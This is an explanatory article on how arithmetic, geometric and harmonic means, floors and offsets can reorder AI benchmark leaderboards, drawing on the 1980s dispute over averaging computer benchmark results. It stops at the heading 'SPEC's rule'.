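# How the choice of averaging rule shapes AI capability and safety leaderboards

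## How a leaderboard turns many scores into one

An AI leaderboard ranks AI models by their results on tests. A few leaderboards use a single test, but many use a suite, which is a set of tasks such as programming problems, science questions and office work. Each model gets a separate score for every task, so the people who run the leaderboard have to combine those scores before they can rank the models. The formula they use is the averaging rule. It is usually the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, but the geometric mean and the harmonic mean are alternatives.

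The choice of averaging rule can decide which model comes first. In a reversal, two models swap places when the rule changes but their task scores don't. Computer engineers argued over the same three formulas in the 1980s when ranking machines.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) represents benchmark results as a grid with a row for each model and a column for each task. A "benchmark operator" is any function that takes the whole grid and returns an ordering of the models. Averaging each row and sorting the results is one such function. Others, such as win rates, ignore the size of the scores and use only which model beat which on each task. Under this definition, everything that happens before the grid is filled is separate from the averaging rule, though it can change the ranking just as much.

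### From answers to a ranking

A task normally consists of many items. A grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the task score is the share of right answers. If a model attempts the same items several times, the testers also have to combine the attempts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, divides correct attempts by all attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the firm's index, has 66 tasks and three attempts at each, so a model that succeeded in 99 of the 198 attempts would score 50%. *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes a leaderboard of 34 very long software tasks. Each model tries each task five times, every trial earns between 0 and 100%, and the task score is the mean of the five. Task scores are therefore usually arithmetic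 means already before anyone combines them.

Scoring within a task can also be much stricter than an average. In AutomationBench-AA, an office automation test in Artificial Analysis's index, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail (a condition it must leave intact), no matter how many objectives it completed.

Some task scores are not percentages and need normalisation, which means rescaling them against a reference. The largest office-work test in the Artificial Analysis index produces an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. The firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a model rated 1,000 enters the index as 0.25. Since this test carries 15% of the total, 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on the final 100-point scale, and a different divisor would change that value.

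Combining scores also requires choosing a weight for each task. The simplest policy is to weight every task equally, as SuperGLUE, a 2019 suite of English language-understanding tasks, does. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) quotes the SuperGLUE designers' explanation that they were "lacking a fair criterion" for any other weights. When tasks differ in size, equal task weights give individual test examples unequal weights. One SuperGLUE task has 146 test examples and another has 10,000, so a single answer in the smaller task moves the overall score roughly 68 times as far.

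Pooling tasks with equal weight gives categories with more tasks a larger share of the score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how chance affects leaderboards, pools 318 tasks from the LiveBench suite this way. Of these, 128 test coding, 140 test language and 50 test instruction following. Instruction following therefore makes up 16% of the pooled score, but would make up a third if the three categories had equal weight.

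Other weights reflect a stated purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for single professions, which weight each capability by how often it appears in that field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, multi-step office work has a weight of 30%.

After these steps, the averaging rule combines each model's weighted task scores into one overall score. The leaderboard then ranks the models by that score.

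### The three means

A model's scores on n tasks are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. If the leaderboard weights the tasks, their weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, which add up to 1.

| Averaging rule | Equal weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ |
| Geometric mean | n-th root of x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ) | 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ) |

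Two hypothetical models are tested on three tasks. Model A is excellent at the first two and poor at the third. Model B is fairly good at all three.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 54.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 |

A leads B by 1.7 points on the arithmetic mean but trails by 5.9 on the geometric mean and 14.3 on the harmonic mean. B's three averages are almost identical (68.33, 68.29 and 68.25) because its scores are close together. A's averages fall steeply because the geometric and harmonic means are more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to its one low score.

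Changing the task weights can produce the same swap. If the third task counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A's arithmetic mean drops to 60.0 and B's to 67.5. This is not a reversal in the sense used here, because the averaging rule stays the same. But anyone who sees two leaderboards disagree has to check the weights before attributing the difference to the averaging rule.

For any list of positive scores, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, which is at least as large as the harmonic mean. All three are equal only when all the scores are equal. For two scores a and b, the first inequality holds because (√a − √b)² cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab), and halving both sides gives the inequality. It holds for longer lists because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, which makes the logarithm of an average at least as large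 as the average of the logarithms. The second inequality comes from applying the first to the reciprocals of the scores and then taking the reciprocal of both sides. These inequalities order the three averages of a single model's scores, but they don't determine which of two models ranks higher, because the drop from one average to the next can be large for one model and tiny for the other.

The geometric and harmonic means also need positive scores. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The harmonic mean is then undefined, because zero has no reciprocal, though Cook (2009) defines it as zero in that case. Real suites don't always meet this requirement. Shavrina and Malykh point out that a diagnostic test in SuperGLUE uses a correlation coefficient, which can be negative.

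A common way to handle zero scores is to set a floor, a small positive number that replaces any score below it. The size of the floor affects the average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive domains with a floor of one millionth. GPT-5 had one zero, for storing long-term memories. Its arithmetic mean was 58%, its geometric mean 16% and its harmonic mean 0%. Raising the floor a hundredfold would multiply the geometric mean by the tenth root of 100, about 1.58, and bring it from 16% to roughly 25% with no change in the model.

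### Transform, average, transform back

All three formulas apply a function to every score, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the function. The arithmetic mean uses a function that leaves the scores unchanged, the geometric mean uses the logarithm, and the harmonic mean uses the reciprocal.

Model A's scores are 90, 90 and 30. Their natural logarithms are 4.500, 4.500 and 3.401, which average 4.134. The number whose logarithm is 4.134 is 62.4, the geometric mean of the scores. Their reciprocals are 0.0111, 0.0111 and 0.0333, which average 0.0185. One divided by that average is 54.0, the harmonic mean.

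de Carvalho (2016), in *Mean, What do you Mean?*, traces the recipe to a note that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1930. Kolmogorov asked what a formula must do to deserve the name of a mean, and set four conditions:

- It varies continuously with the scores and rises when any one of them rises.
- The order in which the scores are listed makes no difference.
- The mean of identical scores is that score.
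- Replacing some of the scores by their own mean, repeated as many times as there were scores, leaves the overall mean unchanged.

Kolmogorov proved that every formula meeting these conditions transforms the scores, averages the results, and then reverses the transformation on that average. All three means meet the conditions, so choosing among them requires some other criterion.

The fourth condition guarantees that averaging within each category and then across categories gives the same overall score as averaging all the tasks at once, provided that each category is weighted in proportion to its number of tasks and both stages use the same mean. If a leaderboard weights its categories equally, or takes an arithmetic mean within categories and a geometric mean across them, the two methods can give different overall scores.

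De Carvalho also describes the arithmetic mean as the number with the smallest total squared distance from the scores. The same is true of the geometric mean if distance is measured between logarithms, and of the harmonic mean if it is measured between reciprocals. Choosing a mean therefore amounts to choosing the scale on which a gap between two scores counts as large or small.

The power means are a family of averages computed by raising each score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. The arithmetic mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its values approach the geometric mean as p approaches 0 from either side, so the geometric mean is used there. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest score, and as p rises towards infinity, it approaches the highest. Model A's lowest score is 30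 and its highest is 90, while model B's are 65 and 70. The two models tie at a value of p between 0.75 and 0.76, with A ahead for every larger p and B ahead for every smaller p.

Fourati interprets the exponent as controlling compensation, the extent to which a high score on one task makes up for a low score on another. At p = 1, compensation is complete, so a point gained on one task cancels a point lost on another. Taking the minimum allows no compensation. Fourati argues that a measure of general intelligence should use an exponent well below 1, because a system that cannot form lasting memories is not general however well it does mathematics. But Fourati thinks the minimum goes too far, since the overall score then rises only when the weakest domain improves. Fourati's own measure averages the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. This makes the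 result less dependent on any single exponent, but the range from −1 to 1 is still a choice.

### Rules in current use

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in the version current in November 2026, is a weighted arithmetic mean. It covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Raschka's online gallery of language-model designs lists the category values for one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their arithmetic mean is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The match may be less close for other models, because the total uses a frozen value of one rating that Artificial Analysis keeps updating on its website. A geometric mean of the same four values would be 23.7, and a harmonic mean would be 21.5. The model's rank might not change, because other models' totals would also fall.

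FrontierSWE uses the arithmetic mean of its 34 task scores. AlgoTune has 154 tasks in which models try to make existing code run faster. Each task score is a speedup, the old running time divided by the new one, so 2× means the code runs in half the time. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, AlgoTune's headline score is the harmonic mean of these speedups.

A leaderboard can also combine scores without averaging them. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a statistical model to results from many tests, using the models that have taken more than one test to estimate how difficult each test is. According to Epoch AI, good results on harder tests are then stronger evidence of a model's general capability, and nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

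These leaderboards use different kinds of task scores. A percentage of correct answers has a ceiling, a speedup has none, and an Elo rating has no natural zero, which affects whether ratios between scores are meaningful. The leaderboards also serve different purposes. Someone choosing a model for a wide mix of jobs may let strength in one make up for weakness in another, but someone who needs a model that fails at nothing will not. What must be true of the scores and the ranking's purpose for a particular averaging rule to be the right one?

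## Why the three means rank the same models differently

The three means differ in how much an extra point on a task raises a model's average. The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount whichever task the point is on. The geometric mean rises more when the point is on a task where the model scores low, and this difference is much larger for the harmonic mean.

### The value of one more point

The table shows how much each mean rises when the score on task i goes up by one point. A is the arithmetic mean of the model's n scores, G the geometric mean and H the harmonic mean. The last column is for a model that scores 90 on one task and 30 on another.

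| Averaging rule | Gain from one more point on task i | Points on the strong task that equal one point on the weak task |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1/n | 1 |
| Geometric | G/(n·xᵢ) | 3 |
| Harmonic | H²/(n·xᵢ²) | 9 |

These gains are the derivatives of the three formulas. The logarithm of G is the average of the scores' logarithms, so a small rise in xᵢ raises ln G by 1/(n·xᵢ) per point, and therefore raises G by G/(n·xᵢ) per point. For the harmonic mean, 1/H is the average of the scores' reciprocals, so the same rise lowers 1/H by 1/(n·xᵢ²) per point and raises H by H²/(n·xᵢ²) per point.

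Dividing the gain on one task by the gain on another gives an exchange rate between them. The factors G and H² cancel, so the rate is the ratio of the two scores for the geometric mean (90/30 = 3) and the square of that ratio for the harmonic mean (3² = 9). For a power mean with exponent p, the rate is that ratio raised to the power 1 − p. If the tasks have different weights, the rate is also multiplied by the ratio of the weights.

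The rates are exact only for very small changes. If the weak score rises by a whole point, from 30 to 31, the geometric mean stays the same when the strong score falls from 90 to 87.1, and the harmonic mean stays the same when the strong score falls from 90 to 82.1.

For model A from the previous section, with scores of 90, 90 and 30, an extra point on the third task adds about 0.33 to the arithmetic mean, 0.69 to the geometric and 1.08 to the harmonic, which therefore rises by more than the score itself. But a weak score also limits the harmonic mean. *A nonlinear PPH-type reconstruction based on equilateral triangles* (2022), a paper on numerical methods, proves that the harmonic mean of three positive values is always less than three times the smallest. If a model scores 10 on one of three tasks, its harmonic mean must be below 30, and perfect scores on the other two would bring it only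 to 25.

### When a reversal is impossible

None of the three means falls when a score rises, so a model that scores at least as high as another on every task cannot rank lower under any of them. Two means can therefore rank a pair of models in opposite orders only if each model beats the other on at least one task.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored higher in seven domains and the same in the other three, and its total was 57 against GPT-4's 27. Because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain, switching to a different mean can alter the size of its lead but cannot put GPT-4 in front.

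With equal weights, a weaker condition is enough. One model does at least as well as another on all three means if its lowest score is at least as high, the sum of its two lowest scores is at least as high, and so on up to the sum of all its scores. Model B (70, 70, 65) is ahead of model A on the lowest score (65 to 30) and the sum of the two lowest (135 to 120), but behind on the sum of all three (205 to 210). A therefore has the higher arithmetic mean, and the condition does not rule out B being ahead on another mean.

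If two models have the same positive score on a task, that task doesn't affect their order under any of the three means. The order depends on the sum of the models' scores for the arithmetic mean, of their logarithms for the geometric mean, and of their reciprocals for the harmonic mean, and the task adds the same amount to both models' sums. A very hard task can therefore lower every model's average without changing the ranking, if all the models get the same positive score on it.

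### How close two models must be

The gap between a model's arithmetic mean and its other two means depends mostly on how spread out its scores are. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores, the square root of their average squared distance from A. When s is small compared with A,

- G ≈ A − s²/(2A)
- H ≈ A − s²/A

*Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous populations* (2024) derives the first formula by writing each score as A(1 + y), where y is its relative distance from the mean. The values of y average zero and their squares average s²/A². For small y, ln(1 + y) is close to y − y²/2, so the average logarithm of the scores is close to ln A − s²/(2A²). Taking the exponential gives the formula for G. The same method works for the harmonic mean, because 1/(1 + y) is close to 1 − y + y².

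Suppose model 1 leads model 2 on the arithmetic mean, and both averages are close to some value A. Subtracting one approximation from the other shows that the geometric mean reverses the order when

A₁ − A₂ < (s₁² − s₂²)/(2A)

For the harmonic mean, the right-hand side is twice as large. The ranking reverses only if the leader has more uneven scores and a small lead. If two models average about 70, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, the geometric mean reverses leads of up to about 0.9 points, and the harmonic mean reverses leads of up to about 1.8. If the averages were about 35 with the same standard deviations, both limits would double, so larger leads can be reversed on hard suites, where averages are low.

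Much of the spread in a model's scores arises because some tasks are harder for all models. Two models that are strong and weak on the same tasks have similar values of s, so the terms in s² largely cancel when the models are compared.

The approximations are less accurate for very uneven scores. The formula gives the correct harmonic mean for model B, 68.25, but gives 58.6 for model A, whose harmonic mean is 54.0. The direction of the unevenness also matters. *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means* (2014) shows that, for a given arithmetic mean and standard deviation, the geometric mean is highest when one score is above the rest and the rest are equal. Scores of 30, 30 and 90 have the same arithmetic mean and standard deviation as scores of 70, 70 and 10, but the geometric mean is 43.3 for the first set and 36.6 for the second. One exceptionally bad result therefore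 pulls the geometric mean further below the arithmetic mean than one exceptionally good result does.

### Zeros and floors

As a score approaches zero, the value of an extra point grows without limit in the geometric mean. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so every model with at least one zero ties for last place, however good its other results. The same happens with the harmonic mean if it is defined as zero when any score is zero. Raising scores below a small positive floor to that floor avoids this, but the floor chosen can decide how the models rank.

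Suppose one model scores 0, 90 and 90, and another scores 5, 20 and 20. Their arithmetic means are 60 and 15.

| Floor | First model, geometric | Second model, geometric | First model, harmonic | Second model, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.9 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 0.3 | 10.0 |

The geometric mean puts the first model ahead if the floor is above 0.247, but the harmonic mean does so only if the floor is above 3.6. The test results don't determine which floor to use.

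If two models have the same number of zeros, a floor below all their positive scores changes both averages but not their order. If the numbers differ, the model with fewer zeros always ranks higher if the floor is small enough, whatever the other scores are.

Even when the floor does not change the ranking, it can change how large a lead appears. In the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 has one zero and GPT-4 has four. With each domain rescaled to 100 points, a floor of 1 point gives geometric means of 38.6 for GPT-5 and 9.3 for GPT-4, a ratio of about 4. Fourati used a floor of one millionth of full marks, or 0.0001 points on this scale, which lowers the means to 15.3 and 0.23 and raises the ratio to 66.

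*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses a much smaller floor. It compares how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI models, using three measures. It rescales each measure so that the best organisation gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if the worst is only slightly behind the rest. The main index uses another method, but the paper also provides arithmetic and geometric means as a check, and for the geometric mean it raises zeros to 10⁻⁹.

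They correctly describe the effect on other scores as negligible, but the floor matters a great deal for the organisation with the zero. If that organisation had the top score of 1 on the other two measures, its geometric mean would be the cube root of 10⁻⁹, or 0.001. An organisation with 0.01 on all three measures would score ten times as much. On the arithmetic mean, the first organisation would lead by 0.67 to 0.01. With a floor of 10⁻³, it would lead on the geometric mean too.

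A larger floor softens the geometric mean's penalty for low scores but hides differences below the floor. In *VAHBench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) test whether AI agents can produce complete short dramas on video. They raise any quality score below 0.05 to 0.05, then take the geometric mean of three such scores, each between 0 and 1. They apply the same floor to completeness, so an agent that delivers nothing gets the same completeness score as one whose work earns 0.04. They score a failed check as zero before applying the floor, but leave any check they could not carry out out of the average.

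Changing the floor in a harmonic mean can change which model ranks first. SWE-fficiency, a suite of 498 tasks in which AI agents speed up existing software, divides each agent's speedup by that of an expert's solution and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, with a floor of 0.001. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) raised the floor to 0.5 and changed nothing else. Six of the eight submissions they compared changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first.

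### Offsets and the Crafter score

Another remedy is to add a constant to every score before taking the geometric mean, then subtract it from the result. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) does this for Crafter, a survival game in which AI agents gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. For each of the game's 22 achievements, an agent's success rate is the percentage of its training episodes in which it unlocked that achievement at least once. To calculate the Crafter score, Hafner adds 1 to each percentage, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1.

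Hafner wanted rare successes on hard achievements to count for more than small improvements on easy ones, without having to decide in advance which were hard. On this view, collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead of 0% is a meaningful advance, while collecting wood in 95% instead of 90% is not. With an offset of 1, the first change raises the average logarithm 13 times as much as the second. With an offset of 10, it would raise it only twice as much. The first change raises the arithmetic mean a fifth as much as the second.

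That choice affected the order of two of the learning methods in the original experiments, PPO and Rainbow. Rainbow was better at several easy achievements, such as collecting saplings (97.4% against 66.7%), and also at defeating zombies (39.6% against 2.0%). PPO had recorded success rates above zero on 15 achievements, against 12 for Rainbow, and occasionally collected coal or built a furnace. Recalculating from the published success rates gives these results:

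| | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 100 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.6 | 10.4 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Rainbow | 4.4 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 23.5 |

PPO leads with Hafner's offset, but Rainbow leads with the other two offsets and on the arithmetic mean. On these rounded rates, the order changes at an offset between 2 and 3. As the offset grows, the result approaches the arithmetic mean, because the added constant makes the differences between scores small in relative terms. PPO and Rainbow were nearly tied on the official measure, with published Crafter scores of 4.6 ± 0.3 and 4.3 ± 0.2, averaged over ten training runs.

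Researchers still use the Crafter score. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports it alongside the average proportion of achievements unlocked, which is an arithmetic mean.

The effect of an offset of 1 also depends on the units. Adding 1 to success rates written as fractions would be the same as adding 100 to percentages, and would have put Rainbow ahead. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, analyse this problem in economics, where researchers often add 1 to quantities such as earnings before taking the logarithm. They prove that if a policy changes how many people have zero earnings, a change of units can give its estimated effect any size. In half the published papers they re-examined, which used a similar transformation, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%. Taking logarithms doesn't settle how much a move from zero to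 a positive value is worth, so Chen and Roth suggest that researchers who care about that move state its value explicitly.

The offset could also be calculated from the data. *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros* (2018) calls adding 1 arbitrary and chooses an offset that keeps the result within a set relative distance of the ordinary geometric mean of the positive values. Because this offset varies between data sets, the paper compares several by applying the smallest of their offsets to all of them. On a leaderboard, adding a model could lower that shared offset and reorder the existing models.

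The last column below compares these remedies by their exchange rate, which is the number of points on a task with full marks that equal one point on a task at the bottom of the scale. For a floor, the bottom of the scale means just above the floor, because a gain that stays below it doesn't change the mean. Full marks on SWE-fficiency here means matching the expert.

| Score | Mean | Treatment of low scores | Highest exchange rate |
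|---|---|---|---|
| VAHBench quality | Geometric | Floor of 0.05 out of 1 | 20 |
| Crafter | Geometric | Offset of 1 on a 100-point scale | 101 |
| Fourati's geometric mean | Geometric | Floor of 10⁻⁶ out of 1 | 1 million |
| SWE-fficiency | Harmonic | Floor of 0.001 | 1 million |
| Token Efficiency Index check | Geometric | Floor of 10⁻⁹ out of 1 | 1 billion |

### Whether uneven scores deserve a penalty

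The main argument for a penalty is that some abilities depend on others. Fourati compares an AI system to an engineered system whose weakest part limits the whole, and considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of zero on memory storage. Using Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 15 to 54. If memory is the bottleneck, the geometric mean describes the improvement better. But much of its increase comes from the floor that replaces the zero. With a floor of 1 point, the geometric mean would rise from 38.6 to 54.

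Fourati also points out that GPT-5's score of 24% on his combined measure is close to its results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test, while its arithmetic mean is far higher. This is weak support for his measure, because a model's percentage on a test depends on how difficult the test's designers made the questions, so percentages from different tests can be close by coincidence.

Some evidence comes from search engines. In *Score Aggregation Techniques in Retrieval Experimentation*, Ravana and Moffat (2009) tried several averages on past results from TREC, a series of search evaluations. When many scores were close to zero, an adjusted geometric mean ranked the systems more consistently than the arithmetic mean. Standardising the scores first also made the rankings more consistent, and did so more reliably, so the improvement did not require penalising uneven scores.

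One objection to penalizing low scores is that they may reflect the task more than the model. Hafner and Fourati use the geometric mean for nearly opposite reasons. Hafner treats a low success rate as the mark of a hard achievement, where any progress deserves extra credit, while Fourati treats a low score as a deficiency that should hold the total down. The formula uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

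Chance also has the greatest influence on low scores. Suppose one model answers 1 of 50 questions correctly on a hard task and another answers 2, for scores of 2% and 4%. In the geometric mean, that one extra answer counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on another 50-question task, which takes 20 more correct answers. In the harmonic mean, it counts more than going from 40% to 100% on the other task.

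A faulty task can distort a ranking when it affects some models more than others. If every model fails it equally, the equal scores cancel and it does little harm. When Chen and colleagues reran the expert solutions to SWE-fficiency's tasks on four types of machine, only 411 of the 498 met the suite's validity rule every time. They also found that each submission's ten lowest-scoring tasks supplied between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum of reciprocals that determines its harmonic mean. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task supplied a third of that sum. A failure on such a task may be a serious defect in the agent's work, and Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark can reasonably penalize it heavily. They recommend publishing how much each task contributes to the score, so that readers can see when a few failures have decided a model's rank.

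## The dispute over averaging computer benchmarks

Computer engineers in the 1980s compared machines by timing the same few programs on each one. Some programs ran hundreds of times longer than others, so engineers often divided each time by the time on a reference machine and took the arithmetic mean of the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the result depended on which machine was the reference, and proposed the geometric mean instead. Two years later the computer designer James Smith replied that the geometric mean was also wrong. Engineers were still publishing new arguments in 2026.

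### Five programs on three machines

Fleming and Wallace re-examined running times from a 1984 paper on the RISC I processor. The paper covered five programs on three machines, R, M and Z. Lower numbers are better.

| Program | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 417 | 244 | 134 |
| F | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| H | 66 | 153 | 135 |
| I | 39,449 | 33,527 | 66,000 |
| K | 772 | 368 | 369 |
| Total | 40,787 | 34,362 | 66,708 |

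Dividing M's times by R's gives 0.59, 0.84, 2.32, 0.85 and 0.48. The arithmetic mean of these ratios is 1.01, so M appears to be 1% slower than R. Dividing R's times by M's gives a mean of 1.32, so R appears to be 32% slower than M. With Z as the reference, Z comes out fastest:

| Reference machine | R | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| M | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Z | 1.50 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

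Each machine looks faster when it is the reference. This follows partly from the inequality between the arithmetic and harmonic means, which implies that the average of the ratios multiplied by the average of their reciprocals is at least 1. So when each machine is compared with the other as the reference, both can look slower, but they can't both look faster.

The geometric mean gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference. M's geometric mean is 0.86 relative to R, and R's is 1/0.86, or 1.17, relative to M. Fleming and Wallace printed 0.84 for Z relative to R, which put Z first. Their table gives Z's ratio on program K as 0.45, but 369/772 is 0.48. Correcting this raises Z's mean to 0.85, which leaves the order unchanged but reduces Z's lead over M to less than 1%.

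They drew three rules from examples like this:

1. Do not use the arithmetic mean to average normalised numbers.
2. Use the geometric mean for that purpose.
3. Use the sum of the raw results whenever that total means something.

The third rule could overturn the ranking in their own example. Z comes first on the geometric mean but has by far the longest total time, nearly twice M's. Z is slow at program I, which accounts for 97% of the total on R and 99% on Z. On the other four programs together, Z takes 708, M takes 835 and R takes 1,338. Z would have the shortest total only if program I ran for less than 0.4% of its actual length. Someone whose work consists mostly of jobs like program I should avoid Z, but a test program's length may reflect only the input size its author happened to choose.

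### Why only the geometric mean fits normalised results

Fleming and Wallace also proved a theorem. They considered any function f that turns n positive numbers into one, and set three conditions:

- Reflexive: if all the numbers equal x, the result is x.
- Symmetric: the order of the numbers makes no difference.
- Multiplicative: multiplying two lists entry by entry and then applying f gives the same result as applying f to each list and multiplying the two results.

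Only the geometric mean meets all three. For three numbers a, b and c, the proof runs as follows.

1. By symmetry, f(a, b, c), f(b, c, a) and f(c, a, b) are equal, so their product is the cube of f(a, b, c).
2. By the multiplicative condition, that product is also f(a×b×c, b×c×a, c×a×b).
3. All three entries are now the same number, abc, so by the reflexive condition the result is abc.
4. The cube of f(a, b, c) is therefore abc, and f(a, b, c) is its cube root.

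With n numbers, the same argument uses n rotations of the list and ends with the n-th root.

The arithmetic and harmonic means fail the multiplicative condition. Multiplying the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) entry by entry gives (2, 2), whose mean is 2 under any of the three formulas. But each original list has an arithmetic mean of 1.5 and a harmonic mean of about 1.33, so multiplying the two lists' means gives 2.25 and about 1.78, respectively, instead of 2.

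The multiplicative condition makes the choice of reference machine irrelevant. It implies that the mean of a machine's ratios equals the mean of its times divided by the mean of the reference machine's times, so the reference machine's mean cancels when an engineer compares two machines. The condition also makes the length of each program irrelevant, because running one program for ten times as long multiplies every machine's mean by the same factor. Later work generalised the theorem to other quantities measured on ratio scales.

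The proof is sound, so the dispute is over whether a summary of computer performance should meet the multiplicative condition. Engineers who have only normalised results need some way to keep the choice of reference machine from affecting the summary, but those who have the raw times can add them up without a reference machine.

### Smith's case for total time

*Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) starts from the premise that the time a computer needs for a given amount of computation is the ultimate measure of its performance. If two computers run the same set of programs, the one that finishes first is faster. A good summary should therefore be proportional to total time if it is in seconds, and inversely proportional to it if it is a rate.

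Engineers in scientific computing usually reported rates, in millions of floating-point operations per second (mflops). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on numbers that may have fractional parts. Smith imagined two programs that each perform 100 million such operations, and ran them on three imaginary computers:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
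| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Program 1, mflops | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Program 2, mflops | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean, mflops | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean, mflops | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean, mflops | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

By the arithmetic mean, computer 1 is ten times as fast as computer 3, although it takes 25 times as long to finish. The geometric mean correctly ranks computer 3 first but ties the other two, even though computer 1 takes nine times as long as computer 2. Only the harmonic mean preserves the ratios between the total times.

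This agreement holds for any set of programs that do equal amounts of work. Let each of n programs perform F operations, and let program i take Tᵢ seconds, so that its rate is F/Tᵢ. The reciprocal of that rate is Tᵢ/F. The harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of these reciprocals:

n / (T₁/F + T₂/F + … + Tₙ/F) = nF / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

The numerator on the right is the total number of operations and the denominator is the total time. Engineers calculate the rate of a single program this way, and Smith asked why splitting the work between two programs should change the method. If the programs do different amounts of work, weighting each one by its share of the operations restores the equality. For results in seconds, the arithmetic mean also reflects the total time, because it is that total divided by n.

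Smith was particularly worried about new computers that were very fast on some programs and ordinary on others. Suppose a machine runs one program at 1 mflops while its speed on an equally large second program rises from 1 to 1,000 mflops. The arithmetic mean rises to 500.5 and the geometric mean to 31.6, but the harmonic mean rises only to just below 2. The machine still has to finish the slow program, so even running the second program infinitely fast would only halve the total time.

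He accepted that the geometric mean gives consistent comparisons whatever the reference machine, but called it "consistently wrong". He proposed totalling the times first and normalising afterwards. The ratio of two machines' total times doesn't depend on the reference machine either, so this independence is a reason to prefer the geometric mean only if each program's times have already been normalised separately.

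Smith argued the point further by reusing Table IX of Fleming and Wallace's paper, which weights one program at 0.6 and another at 0.4. The table's three machines are different from those in the RISC I example.

| | Weight | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, time | 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2, time | 0.4 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

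Y is slowest on the arithmetic mean and fastest on the geometric mean. It takes half as long as X on program 1 and twice as long on program 2. With equal weights, these two differences would cancel in the geometric mean, but program 1 has the larger weight, so Y comes out ahead. The arithmetic mean depends on the amount of time gained or lost. Y saves 10 units of time on program 1 and loses 40 on program 2, and the extra weight on program 1 is far too small to make up for that.

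The example is less damaging to Fleming and Wallace than it looks because, as Smith acknowledged, they had used this table to illustrate their third rule and had also recommended the arithmetic mean for it. The two papers agree about cases where the total time has a meaning. In other cases, Smith would still choose a workload and add up the times, while Fleming and Wallace thought a summary didn't need a workload.

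### SPEC's rule

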